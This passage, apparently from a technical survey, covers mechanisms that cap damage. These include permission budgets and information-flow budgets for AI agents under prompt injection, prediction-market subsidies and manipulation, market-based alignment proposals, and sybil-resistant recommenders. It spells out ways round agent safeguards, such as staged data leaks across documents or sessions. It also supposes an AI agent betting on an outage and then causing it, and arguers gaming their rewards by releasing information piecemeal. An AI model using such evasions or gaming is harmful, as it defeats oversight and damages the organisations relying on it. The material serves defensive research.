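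Even the sample weights are hard to defend as measures of damage. The production database has a weight of 0.88, about the same as six calendar entries combined, so an agent with enough budget to change seven entries could instead destroy the database if its permissions allowed it. Few companies would consider these losses comparable. If losing the database were 10,000 times as bad as losing a calendar entry, a database weight of 1 would imply a calendar weight of 0.0001, far below the 0.14 at which the scale starts.

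Each weight also applies to a resource rather than an action, so reading one row of the database uses the same 0.88 of the budget as deleting all of it. A company could list tables or rows as separate resources, but it would have to set many more weights. It could instead deduct each action's predicted harm from the budget, but those predictions would introduce errors.

*Bounded Agents* includes other checks that make a bad weight less dangerous. Each session has a separate limit on irreversible actions, which can be zero. Actions with a high impact score also need a person's approval, and each approval is valid once, for that exact action. These checks still rely on someone having recognised that the action was irreversible or high-impact.

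### When two harmless permissions are harmful together

Adding up weights assumes that the harm from two actions is the sum of their separate harms. Reading a confidential file or emailing a supplier may do no damage on its own, but an agent that does both can leak the file. *Bounded Agents* handles this with a list of forbidden combinations. The gate records the types of action taken in the session, and once the agent has read confidential data, it blocks any outside email. This is equivalent to raising the weight of an email above any budget the agent could have left.

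If every harmful outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the list, and the gate checks actions one at a time, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a harmful outcome. The proof depends on the list being complete. The paper's test of omissions was run on InjecAgent, a public benchmark of attacks on agents that includes 544 attempts to steal data. With the full list of eight pairs, none of the attempts succeeded. With one pair removed, 39.9% did.

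A list of forbidden pairs can also miss an attack in stages. An agent might read a file, copy it into a second document and send that document to a colleague without using any forbidden pair. The software can catch this only if somebody has thought to forbid the longer sequence. It doesn't catch an agent that reads the file in one session and emails it in the next, because the software's memory covers only one session. Some jobs also require a forbidden pair, such as reading a contract and emailing it to a client. The person who starts the session may allow that pair in advance, but the guarantee then no longer covers it.

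A harsher test inserted the attacker's chosen action directly into the agent's work, as if the attacker controlled the model. Data theft, which had succeeded in 75% to 100% of attempts depending on the setting, fell to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as adding false calendar events. Most of the attacks that got through used the same type of action as the user's own task. A list of combinations cannot block an allowed action that is harmful by itself, and on InjecAgent 60.4% of direct-harm attacks still succeeded.

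The protections made the agent less useful. Across 949 pairings of a task with an attack, its task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the gate refused them all. In the banking tasks, the stricter setting cut completion from 68.8% to 50.0%. These figures measure the combined effect of all the system's checks, not the effect of the blast-radius budget alone.

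### Budgets for untrusted information

The inserted actions in that test represent what an attacker can get the agent to do by planting instructions in an email or web page it reads. An agent that never read outside text would be immune to this attack but couldn't do much office work. *Trident* (2026) describes a system that lets outside text influence the agent's plan but limits that influence with a budget.

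The system uses three language models. One plans the work and never receives untrusted text. Another reads the text but can't take any actions. A third writes the rules for the task using only trusted information, such as the user's request. The planner gets information about the text through questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A gate deducts log₂ *k* bits from an influence budget, β, for a question with *k* possible answers, so a yes-or-no question uses one bit and a choice among eight suppliers uses three. A separate feedback budget, σ, drops by one bit whenever the planner receives word that a step succeeded or failed and untrusted text could have affected the outcome. Everything else in the text stays sealed. For instance, the planner can have the gate put a sealed amount into a payment form without receiving the number.

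In one recorded run, the user asked the agent to compare offers from two suppliers and pay the cheaper one that could deliver on time, using the account from earlier payments. An attacker had added a note to one offer giving a different bank account. The planner's questions were whether each offer met the deadline, which used two bits of the influence budget, and which of six past transactions belonged to the chosen supplier, which used 2.8 bits because "none of them" was also a possible answer. The number of records in the reply to the payment used another six bits, bringing the total to 10.8. The attacker's note could have changed the answer about the deadline, but no question allowed the attacker's account number as an answer. The system paid the supplier in all three runs of this task, while an agent without defences paid the attacker in all three.

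The two budgets limit the number of different courses the run can take. If everything except the untrusted text stays the same, the planner's behaviour depends only on the answers it receives. A question with *k* possible answers multiplies the number of possible histories by at most *k*, which is 2 to the power of the bits charged. Over the whole run, an attacker can therefore choose among at most 2^(β+σ) histories. With five bits in each budget, that is 1,024. With both budgets empty, it is one, so the attacker can't change what the planner does. The proof has been checked by computer and assumes, among other things, that the tools correctly report which of their outputs untrusted text could have affected.

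This caps influence but not damage. If the rules permit a harmful action, one bit may be enough to choose it. At a practical size of 32 bits for each budget, the number of histories is also enormous, at 2⁶⁴ or about 18 quintillion, and the bound doesn't show how many of them are harmful. The rules about what the agent may do have to limit the harm, for example by allowing only one payment of at most $5,000 to a supplier already on file.

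The paper estimates the effect of a 32-bit cap on each budget, using 45 tasks created for the study in which the attack sits inside text that the agent has to read. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 4.1% to 3.1%, on the pessimistic assumption that the user approves every request. In 1,000 attacked runs, the cap would prevent about ten successful attacks, but the agent would complete about 52 fewer tasks. With three other models, the cap lowered task completion by 8 to 15 percentage points and reduced attack success from 3.4–4.8% to 0.5–1.8%.

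These estimates come from replaying recorded runs. The original runs had budgets so high that they never ran out, and the replay counted a run as a failure if its charges exceeded the cap. A planner that saw its budget shrinking might have asked fewer questions and finished the job, so the cap may cause fewer failures than the replay suggests. The system's main results came from sealing the text, the rules and the user's review, not from the budgets. Even without a cap, no attack on these tasks succeeded under the assumption that the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action.

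A looser cap reduces task completion less but also stops fewer attacks. *Trident* also tested budgets set just high enough for 95% of the successful runs without an attack. Depending on the model, this gave an influence budget of 39 to 88 bits and a feedback budget of 10 to 23. In replays of the runs with these looser caps, task completion fell by 1 to 5 points and attack success by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

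Unlike the inherited counts in *Bounded Agents*, the budgets in *Trident* can cover agents working side by side, because all the planners share one gate and one pair of budgets. In a small trial with a coordinator and several specialist agents, the system completed 55.6% of tasks under attack, the same share as a single agent. But each new task comes with new budgets, so an attacker who can plant text in a hundred tasks gets a hundred chances to influence the agent. Only the rules that apply across tasks, or a ledger that carries over from one task to the next, can limit the total damage.

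## Prediction markets with a fixed subsidy

In a prediction market, traders bet on future events. A share that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise might sell for 70 cents, and people read that price as a forecast of 70%. An organisation can use such a market to get forecasts from people or AI systems it has no reason to trust, because traders who push the price away from the truth lose money on average. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) cites some evidence that the forecasts are good. The Iowa Electronic Market was more accurate than major polls on US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight.

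Many questions attract too few traders for an ordinary prediction market to work. Suppose one engineer knows that a product will ship late, and the engineer's colleagues all know they have no information about the ship date. Nobody will take the other side of the engineer's bet, so the price never reflects what the engineer knows. Hanson's solution is a market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a quoted price. A sponsor covers the program's losses and should expect to lose money, because better-informed people can trade with it whenever its price is wrong. The loss is in effect a fee for their information, and Hanson's pricing rule caps it.

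### The logarithmic rule

Suppose a question has *n* possible outcomes and the market maker sells shares in each of them. Let *q*ᵢ be the number of shares in outcome *i* sold so far. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, a cost function determines what traders pay:

C(*q*) = *b* ln(exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*) + … + exp(*q*ₙ/*b*))

A trader whose purchase changes the totals from *q* to *q*′ pays C(*q*′) − C(*q*). The sponsor chooses the positive number *b* before trading starts. The price of a very small purchase of outcome *i* is the rate at which C rises with *q*ᵢ:

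*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / (exp(*q*₁/*b*) + … + exp(*q*ₙ/*b*))

The prices always add up to 1, and before anyone has traded, each is 1/*n*.

For example, in a market on a yes-or-no question with *b* = 100, both prices start at 0.5. A trader who wants to raise the price of "yes" to 0.9 has to buy 100 × ln 9 = 219.72 shares. They cost 100 × (ln 10 − ln 2) = $160.94, an average of about 73 cents each, because the price rises during the purchase. The shares pay $219.72 if the answer is yes, a profit of $58.78, and nothing if it is no.

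This purchase makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is about 90%. A trader who believes it is 80% makes an average profit of $19.27 by stopping at 0.8 but only $14.84 by going on to 0.9. Traders who care only about their average profit therefore do best by moving the price to the probability they believe.

The cost function limits the sponsor's loss. By the end of trading, the market maker has collected C(*q*) − C(0), and if outcome *i* happens it owes *q*ᵢ, so its loss is *q*ᵢ − C(*q*) + C(0). The sum inside C(*q*) includes exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) and other positive terms, so C(*q*) is always greater than *q*ᵢ. The loss is therefore always less than C(0), which is *b* ln *n*, or $69.31 for the yes-or-no question with *b* = 100.

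This cap holds however many people trade, even if every trader is an AI system that already knows the answer and is colluding with the rest. Each trader in effect pays off the one before, so the sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last prices. If the true outcome started at price *s* and ended at price *p*, the sponsor loses *b* ln(*p*/*s*). Suppose a second trader moves the price from 0.9 to 0.99 and the answer is yes. The second trader makes $9.53, the first still makes $58.78, and the sponsor loses the sum, $68.31. If the second trader had instead moved the price back to 0.5, the sponsor would have lost nothing, whatever the answer.

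### Steady prices cost more

A sponsor who chooses a small *b* has little to lose, but the price then jumps around with every small trade.

| *b* | Sponsor's largest loss | Price of "yes" after a $10 purchase | Cost of moving it from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.93 | 0.82 | $16.09 |
| 100 | $69.31 | 0.55 | $160.94 |
| 1,000 | $693.15 | 0.505 | $1,609.44 |

Informed traders' profits also rise in proportion to *b*, so a larger *b* gives them more reason to do research. With *b* = 10, the first trader to know the answer can make at most $6.93, which is little pay for a day's research.

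The largest possible loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so adding outcomes costs comparatively little. Thirty yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible combinations of answers. A single market on all the combinations can lose at most 30 × $69.31, or about $2,079. This is the same as the maximum for thirty separate markets, but the single market also lets traders bet on how the answers are related.

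The sponsor's loss also depends on the starting price. To keep the expected loss low, Hanson advises starting from the sponsor's own beliefs. If the sponsor correctly believes an event has a 1% chance, starts the price at 0.01, and sets *b* at 100, the average loss is at most $5.60, but the loss could reach $460.52 if the event happens. Starting at 0.5 lowers the maximum loss to $69.31, but the sponsor then pays the first trader about $68 in almost every case for pointing out that the event is unlikely. A sponsor with many small markets would probably prefer the lower average loss, but starting at 0.5 is better for one who could not survive a large loss.

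### When the bound fails

The formula *b* ln *n* sets no limit on the loss if the number of outcomes is unlimited, as when traders can bet on ever narrower bands of tomorrow's temperature. With *b* = 100, the largest possible loss is $230.26 with ten bands, $690.78 with a thousand, and $1,381.55 with a million. Hanson allows new dividing points during trading but warns that they can raise the sponsor's expected cost, so adding them is a kind of refill of the subsidy.

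The design can also handle continuous quantities with a fixed number of share types. For a temperature, the sponsor might sell eleven types, one for every ten degrees from 0 to 100. If the temperature turned out to be 34 degrees, the sponsor would pay 60 cents on each 30-degree share and 40 cents on each 40-degree share. The total payout is a weighted average of the number of 30-degree shares and the number of 40-degree shares, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, and the earlier proof still limits the sponsor's loss to *b* ln 11.

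The bound also assumes that losing traders pay. Suppose the market maker gives credit, and one person opens two accounts. The first moves the price from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second moves it back. If the answer is yes, the first account makes $58.78 and the second owes the same amount. If the answer is no, the second account makes $160.94 and the first owes that amount. The person collects from the winning account and abandons the other, so the sponsor could lose more than twice the maximum. The person can then do this again with new accounts. Hanson calls this "heads I win, tails I'm bankrupt" and requires traders to put up enough to cover their worst outcome. Systems that use reputation in place of money have the same problem if new accounts start with some reputation.

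Finally, the market maker has to calculate its prices exactly. In 2003 Hanson put the practical limit at about a billion combinations. Beyond that, a program can only approximate the prices, and they may contradict each other. A trader who finds a pattern in the errors can buy at one price, sell the equivalent at another, and repeat the trade. Hanson's remedy is to run several smaller market makers that each calculate exactly. Their prices may still disagree, but each has its own maximum loss, so the total loss can't exceed the sum of those maximums.

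### Where the subsidy goes

A cap of $69.31 doesn't specify when the sponsor will lose the money, or at what prices. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) studies this for yes-or-no questions by measuring the rate at which informed traders profit when news arrives and the market maker's price is out of date.

If the price is an accurate forecast, the sponsor's remaining loss under the logarithmic rule is on average at most *b* times the entropy of the price, a standard measure of uncertainty. With *b* = 100, that is $69.31 at a price of 0.5, $32.51 at 0.9 and $5.60 at 0.99. Moallemi and colleagues call a pricing rule uniform if a given amount of news loses the sponsor the same fraction of this remaining amount at any price. They prove that the uniform rule has the lowest possible worst-case rate of loss, measured as a fraction of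 the remaining amount.

Which rule is uniform depends on how the price moves. Suppose the question is who will win a match in which the difference in score drifts up and down at random. By the paper's formula, a market maker using the logarithmic rule loses its remaining value about 40% faster at a price of 0.99 than at 0.5. With a rule common on cryptocurrency exchanges, which keeps the product of two reserves constant, it loses its remaining value almost three times as fast at 0.99 as at 0.5, and the rate grows without limit as the price approaches 1. The paper derives a different rule that suits this kind of match, but a sponsor has to know in advance what kind of event the market is about.

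The paper also shows how to spread the loss over time by changing the size of the subsidy on a fixed schedule. For example, to lose a quarter of its money at a steady rate during the match, the sponsor reduces the subsidy in proportion to the square root of the time left, so the subsidy is half its original size when a quarter of the time remains. The schedule controls only the average loss, so any one market can lose more or less than planned. Some schedules require the sponsor to add money as the deadline approaches, so the original deposit no longer caps the total loss.

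### Markets in alignment research

Several proposals for supervising AI systems are modeled on markets, but they generally leave out the fixed subsidy. The best known, *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020), describes training two models around a human judge. One model predicts what the judge will think about a question at the end of the process. The other writes an argument to move the judge as far as possible from that prediction. They repeat this until the prediction stops changing, and the developers then keep only the first model.

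The final prediction resembles a stable market price. If some argument could change the judge's mind, the second model would have used it, so the prediction should reflect what the judge would think after hearing every relevant argument. This may not be the truth because, as Hubinger acknowledges, false arguments can be more convincing than true ones. One suggested safeguard lets the second model question a saved copy of itself about an earlier argument and expose any lie in it.

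Hubinger's proposal has no sponsor and no limit on total reward. It depends on each model optimizing only its reward for the current step, because a model that planned ahead could release its information a little at a time and collect a reward for each piece. An arguer rewarded for each change in a judge's belief could earn twenty rewards by moving the judge from 50% to 90% and back ten times. A trader who did the same under Hanson's rule would gain nothing overall, because each move back cancels the one before.

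Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with existing language models. In each test, one copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, and a second copy of the same model argued against it. They continued until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other or the first copy had given ten judgments. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the first and final answers.

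The experiment covered 16 models and five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 pairings of model and question set and fell in the other 22. Alibaba's Qwen models gained between 6 and 10 percentage points on average, depending on the question set. OpenAI's models gained 2.7 points on a test of common misconceptions and 1 to 2 points on three other sets, but lost a point on questions about justice. The largest gain in any pairing was 20 points and the largest loss was 3.5. Medium-sized models tended to benefit most, perhaps because the largest had less room to improve.

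These results are encouraging, but some of the gain may have come simply from giving the model several more chances to reason, since the baseline was its first answer. Gho and colleagues also assumed good faith and did not test a deceptive trader, which is the case that matters most for safety. The experiment involved no money and did not use Hanson's loss bound, so its only cap was the limit of ten judgments.

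*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends Hubinger's idea from forecasts to decisions in general. It begins with a problem in paying for information as soon as it arrives. Suppose a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. The seller knows one fact that would raise this to 40% and a second that would then lower it to 20%. If the seller is paid according to how much the buyer learns, the seller earns more by withholding the second fact.

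The mechanism therefore delays payment. Copies of an AI model take turns adding information, and after each turn the human records the decision they would now make. When no copy expects to gain by adding more, the human uses everything learned to judge how much each contribution improved the decision. A misleading contribution then earns little, because a later copy has a reason to expose it.

This can still suppress the truth if defending it costs too much. In the paper's counterexample, a low-cost fact supports the right choice, another low-cost fact seems to refute it, and the reply to the refutation costs 100 times what the choice is worth. The first copy expects the refutation and says nothing, so the human makes the wrong choice. The paper leaves a guarantee on how bad the result can get for future work, and it sets no fixed subsidy. A fixed subsidy would fit naturally, though, because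 before costs the rewards add up to the estimated improvement from the first decision to the last, much as payments do under Hanson's rule. A limit on what the decision can be worth would therefore also limit the total reward.

### Acting on a wrong price

Even where Hanson's bound applies, it limits only what the sponsor pays to traders. Suppose a company uses the yes-or-no market with *b* = 100 to decide whether to spend $10 million on a new product. The true chance of success is 50%, but a manipulator who wants the project to go ahead pushes the price to 0.9. This costs the manipulator $160.94 at first and about $51 on average once the bet is settled. The sponsor still loses less than $69.31 in the market, but the inflated price may lead the company to waste $10 million on the product.

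Other traders can make an average of $51 by correcting the price, so a manipulator in a busy market mostly gives them money. In a quiet market, perhaps no better-informed trader will correct the price for $51. The sponsor can make manipulation more expensive by raising *b*, but its own maximum loss rises in proportion. For this manipulation to cost about $51,000 on average, *b* has to be 100,000, and the sponsor could then lose up to $69,315.

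*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a version of this attack in which someone offers to do a job for an organisation that uses market prices to approve proposals. If the price falls because traders doubt the work will get done, the proposer can either do the work or buy shares to hold the price up. When few people trade against the proposer, buying shares costs less than doing the work, and the organisation pays for work it never receives.

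### Rewards for causing unlikely events

A prediction market can also pay people to make its forecasts wrong. Someone who buys a share for one cent and then causes the event gets back a hundred times their money. This incentive is worrying because causing damage is usually easier than preventing it. An AI agent with access to a company's computers, for example, could bet on an outage and then cause it.

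Hanson's cap does not limit this reward. Suppose a market on whether a warehouse will burn down starts at 0.5 with *b* = 100, and honest traders bring the price down to 0.001. An arsonist could then make up to $691 by buying shares and starting a fire. The sponsor would pay only $69 of that, and the honest traders would lose the other $622. The possible reward grows without limit as they push the price lower. At a price of 0.001, someone who was certain of preventing the fire could make at most ten cents.

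One proposed remedy is to equalise the return on each side of the bet. The buyer of a 10-cent share would also have to deposit 80 cents. If the event happened, the buyer would get back $1.80 on an outlay of 90 cents, doubling the money instead of multiplying it by ten. A trader betting against the event would normally pay 90 cents to win $1. This trader would instead put in 10 cents, borrow the other 80, and also double the money if the event didn't happen. The buyers' deposits can fund these loans.

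This helps against a saboteur who is short of money. A saboteur with enough money still makes a profit of 90 cents a share by causing the event and 10 cents by preventing it. An outside lender might also advance the deposit for a small fee, though the risk that the other side won't repay its loan makes this less attractive. The remedy also reduces the return for honest traders who foresee an unlikely disaster, and they are among the most useful traders a market can have. It is probably safer not to run markets on events that a trader could cause cheaply.

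### Bets that are refunded

Organisations that want advice on a decision can run conditional markets, in which a bet counts only if they choose a particular option. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, gives the example of Tesla's board deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. One market would forecast the share price if the board fires Musk, and another would forecast it if he stays. The board would then cancel the bets in the market for the option it rejected. Hanson proposed governing in this way and named it futarchy.

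The refund gives a manipulator a nearly free way to block a policy. Suppose policy A has a 50% chance of success and policy B an 80% chance, and each has a market that starts at 0.5. The manipulator spends $160.94 to push B's price down to 0.1. The organisation chooses A, cancels the bets on B and returns the $160.94, which the manipulator can use again for the next decision. If the organisation had tried B, the manipulator would have lost $117 on average. Because the bets are cancelled, neither the manipulator nor the sponsor loses money on the B market, however often this happens.

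Honest traders can defeat the attack by buying shares in B until its price passes A's. The organisation could encourage them by promising to try any policy that enough people will back at sufficiently bold odds. But this protects the organisation only if the honest traders together have enough money to outbid the manipulator.

A more obvious fix would be to stop cancelling bets. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes replacing the separate markets with a single one on all combinations of decision and outcome, such as "B is chosen and succeeds". This market never cancels bets, but it still allows the free attack. A trader can buy "B is chosen and fails" and sell "B is chosen and succeeds" in amounts that leave the market's probability that B is chosen unchanged. By Hanson's formula, the trader then neither gains nor loses money if the organisation rejects B,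 just as if the bets had been refunded.

Refunds can also distort prices without anyone trying to manipulate them. Dynomight's thought experiment has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. A day before trading ends, everyone learns which kind B is. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 a share for heads and cancels bets on the other coin.

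Before the announcement, a share in B is worth almost $1. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, the organiser flips A, and B's buyers get their money back, so they risk almost nothing by overpaying. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of B rose to about 90% when a user ran the experiment on the forecasting site Manifold, although A was the better coin given what anyone knew at the time.

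In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are badly biased but attributes the bias to the order of events, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and the decision follows. An organisation can avoid this by announcing the decision time shortly beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. If it doesn't know when it will decide, it can hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. This seems a good answer for a board that controls its own timetable, but it doesn't address the manipulator, who doesn't depend on new information.

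### Choosing policies at random

Hanson adds that prices are also unbiased if the organisation makes some decisions at random and settles bets only on those. If the organisation tries B 5% of the time whatever the prices are, pushing B's price down costs the manipulator an average of $5.85 per decision instead of nothing. To raise that to $117, the sponsor would have to increase *b* from 100 to 2,000, which would bring its largest possible loss to $1,386. Deciding at random would also require the organisation to try policies it had good reason to think were bad.

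Another proposal randomises every decision and gives no refunds. Investors put money behind policies, and the organisation picks one with probability proportional to the money behind it. If the chosen policy falls short of the best possible result, its backers lose money to the backers of the others. The proposal adapts EXP3, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose results are visible only after trying them.

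Suppose a manipulator puts $900 behind policy A, honest investors put $100 behind policy B, and backers lose a share of their stake equal to their policy's shortfall. The organisation has a 90% chance of picking A. If it does and A falls 60% short, the manipulator loses $540 to B's backers, and B has a 64% chance of being picked next time. Condemning B is no longer free, because the manipulator can keep B out only by backing another policy and paying for its failures.

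The method is risky for honest investors, who can lose money on the better policy if it is selected and falls a little short. Conditional markets could run alongside it to make the results less noisy, as long as they don't make the choice. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* raises a harder objection, arguing that randomising either makes markets useless for decisions, fails to remove the bias, or lets the wealthy buy policy. The manipulator in the example, with 90% of the money, does get a 90% chance of choosing the first policy. Losses reduce that influence only after the organisation has tried the policy and suffered the result.

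## Limiting the influence of untrusted raters

A manipulator in a prediction market has to risk money, but websites that rank films, products or news articles usually rely on ratings from people who deposit nothing and can open new accounts for free. On the news site Digg, people could pay a group of users to rate an article highly. An attacker can also act alone by creating fake identities, known as sybils, and using them to rate the article a thousand times.

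Many sites look for suspicious behaviour. Christiano (2017) points out in *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* that they check things like the wording of a review or the age of an account, but that an attacker can build accounts that look authentic. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) describe the Influence Limiter, an algorithm they first published in 2007. It caps the harm that any rater can do to a site's recommendations, without having to tell honest raters from dishonest ones. They also prove that every such cap has to waste some honest information.

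### How the Influence Limiter works

A recommender system predicts how much a particular user, the target, will like an item. Other people's ratings arrive one at a time, and each can change the prediction. If the target later rates the item, the software can measure whether each earlier rating moved the prediction closer to or further from the target's own rating. The Influence Limiter uses these measurements to keep a balance for each rater.

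1. A new rater starts with an influence of *c*/*n*, where *c* is the most damage the site will accept and *n* is the largest number of fake identities it expects one attacker to have.
2. When the rater rates an item, the prediction moves only part of the way to where the rating would normally take it. The less influence the rater has, the less the prediction moves.
3. After the target's verdict, the rater gains influence if the rating improved the prediction and loses influence if it made the prediction worse.

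In a simple version, predictions run from 0 (the target will dislike the item) to 1 (the target will like it). The error is the square of the distance between the prediction and the target's verdict, so it is at most 1 per item. A rater with an influence of 0.2 moves the prediction a fifth of the way toward the one their rating suggests, and gains or loses influence equal to a fifth of the change in error that a full move would have caused. A rater with an influence of 1 or more moves the prediction all the way.

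Suppose *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, so each rater starts with an influence of 0.001. A rater praises an item, which would raise the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 if influence were not limited. With the limit, the prediction rises only to 0.5004. The target likes the item, so the full move would have cut the error from 0.25 to 0.01, an improvement of 0.24. The rater's influence therefore grows by 24%, to 0.00124. If later ratings are equally useful, the growth compounds.

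| Useful ratings so far | Influence | Prediction after the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.503 |
| 20 | 0.074 | 0.530 |
| 30 | 0.635 | 0.754 |
| 33 | 1.210 | 0.900 |

Now suppose the rater is an attacker who, after 30 useful ratings, praises an item that the target dislikes. A full move would have raised the error from 0.25 to 0.81, so the attacker loses 56% of its influence, which drops from 0.635 to 0.279. A second attack leaves 0.123. However many times it attacks, it loses less than 0.635 of influence in total. The 30 useful ratings had earned it 0.634, so the net harm stays below the 0.001 of influence it started with.

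The same reasoning covers any sequence of ratings. A rater's influence can't fall below zero, because a rater with influence *w* never moves the prediction by more than a share *w*, and one item can't add more than 1 to the error. This influence always equals *c*/*n* plus the credit for improvements minus the deductions for harm. Since it is never negative, the deductions can exceed the credit by at most *c*/*n*. Because the error is squared, a partial move does at most its share of the harm and at least its share of the good, so the actual net damage is never more than the deductions minus the credit.

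Resnick and Sami call a recommender *(n, c)-robust* if no attacker with *n* or fewer fake identities can do more than *c* immediate damage, summed over all items. For example, if each identity can do at most 0.001 damage, 1,000 identities can do at most 1 in total, about as much as turning one perfect prediction into a completely wrong one. The attacker can't get around this limit by using one identity to spoil a prediction and another to repair it, because the second gains no more than the first loses.

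The limit for each identity is a hard cap on net immediate damage, under what Resnick and Sami call mild technical assumptions about the attack. The limit for the whole attack depends on the site's guess at *n*. If the attacker turns out to have 5,000 identities, the possible damage rises from 1 to 5. The rules also give honest raters no reason to distort their ratings because, as with the market scoring rule, they gain the most influence by making the prediction as accurate as possible.

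### Harm that the balance misses

The cap applies to net damage, so an attacker who has been helpful for long enough can do a lot of harm at once. This matters when some items are more important than others. An attacker could earn influence by rating thirty cheap films accurately and then use it to recommend a fraudulent investment. Errors about films and errors about investments count equally in the balance. A site could multiply each error by the money at stake, but it would then have to estimate that amount.

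The cap also applies to each target separately. If 10,000 users each get their own recommendations and set of balances, an attacker with 1,000 identities can do one unit of damage to every user, or 10,000 units in all. Sharing one set of balances among all the users would lower the total, but Resnick and Sami leave to future work how to combine information from several targets safely.

The software can deduct influence only if the target rates the item. Someone who lowers the predicted rating of a good book may keep the target from ever reading it, and so lose no influence for the mistake. Resnick and Sami list this kind of selection bias as another open problem.

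Late verdicts can break the cap on damage in the same way that simultaneous calls can break a spending limit. If a new rater praises 1,000 bad items before the target has rated any of them, and the software applies the starting influence of 0.001 to each, the total deduction should be 0.56, but the rater has only 0.001 to lose. To prevent this, the software would have to set aside some of the rater's influence for each rating until the verdict arrived.

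### What the cap costs honest raters

An honest newcomer also starts with almost no influence, so the software makes little use of their early ratings. In the example, an honest rater needs 33 useful ratings to reach full influence. Full influence from the start would have reduced the total error over those 33 items by 7.9, but the limited ratings reduce it by only about 1.6, so the site loses the other 6.3 of error reduction.

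This loss occurs only once. Someone who rates 1,000 items equally well loses the same 6.3 out of a possible 240, or less than 3%, while someone who rates only ten loses more than 99% of their possible contribution. Only items that the target has also rated count, so the cap works best for people who rate many of the same items.

The cost grows slowly with the number of fake identities the site wants to withstand.

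| Fake identities (*n*), with *c* = 1 | Useful ratings needed for full influence | Reduction in error lost per honest rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 65 | 14.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 97 | 21.8 |

Each thousandfold increase adds 32 ratings, because influence grows by a constant percentage. Resnick and Sami proved in general that the information the Influence Limiter discards from an honest rater is at most of the order of log(*n*/*c*). A site that isn't sure how many fake identities an attacker could create can therefore guess high without discarding much more information. Dividing *c* by ten has the same effect as multiplying *n* by ten.

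Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, proved that any (*n*, *c*)-robust recommender must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of log(*n*/*c*) from every genuine rater. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. For example, if 1,000 fake identities guess whether the target will like each item, about one of them will be right ten times in a row by luck. That identity then has the same record as an expert who has been right ten times, so software that trusts the expert must also trust the lucky guesser, whose next rating is as likely to be wrong as right.

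With a million fake identities, about one will be right twenty times in a row by chance. Each doubling of the number of guessers requires about one more correct rating to distinguish a good record from luck, so the number of ratings needed grows logarithmically. The upper and lower bounds differ by a constant factor, so a better algorithm might need fewer than 33 ratings in the example, but the number would still grow as *n* grows.

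If an attacker can create unlimited identities, log(*n*/*c*) can grow without limit. A recommender that is robust against such an attacker has to discard everything that genuine raters contribute. To have both a cap and useful ratings, a site must therefore limit the number of accounts by some other means. If opening an account cost $1, an attack with 1,000 identities would cost $1,000 and do at most one unit of immediate damage to each target.

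### Effects that come later

The word "immediate" in the definition of robustness leaves a serious gap. The Influence Limiter measures how a rating changes the prediction when it arrives, but the rating also stays in the data that the software uses to interpret later ratings.

Suppose the software treats agreement between two raters as strong evidence. A new attacker praises a bad film, which moves the prediction from 0.5 to only 0.5004. An honest rater with full influence then gives the film mild praise. That rating alone would have raised the prediction to 0.6, but because two people now seem to agree, the software raises it to 0.9. When the target dislikes the film, the error is 0.81 instead of 0.36. The attacker has caused an extra 0.45 of damage but loses less than 0.001 of influence, because the software attributes nearly all the error to the honest rater.

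The attacker can gain more influence by using another identity to correct the mistake. If that identity's rating would bring the prediction back from 0.9 to 0.5, its influence grows by 56%. Sixteen such corrections would take it from 0.001 to full influence, even though it would have done little except undo harm that the attacker arranged. It could then use that influence to do much more than 0.001 of net damage.

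Resnick and Sami acknowledge that a rater can mislead a recommender and profit from its mistakes. Traders in a prediction market can do the same to each other, but this is difficult because a trader has to guess how other people will react. A recommender usually applies a well-known formula, so an attacker can calculate a rating's effect in advance. They leave an algorithm that accounts for later effects to future work.

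### Reputation among people who rarely meet

The Influence Limiter needs the same rater to be useful to the same target many times, but in a large online marketplace, a buyer may never see the same reviewer twice. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) presents a protocol for this setting. In its example, members of a community can do each other favours. The giver loses 1 from each favour, and the recipient gains slightly more than 1 on average but sometimes nothing. When a favour seems to fail, the other members can't tell whether the giver was unlucky, the giver never did it, or the recipient is lying.

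For every pair of users, the protocol stores the probability that they should deal with each other. Every probability starts at 1, so newcomers begin with full trust, whereas the Influence Limiter gives them almost none. After each deal, the participants report how it went, and a learning algorithm adjusts the probabilities slightly, raising some and lowering others.

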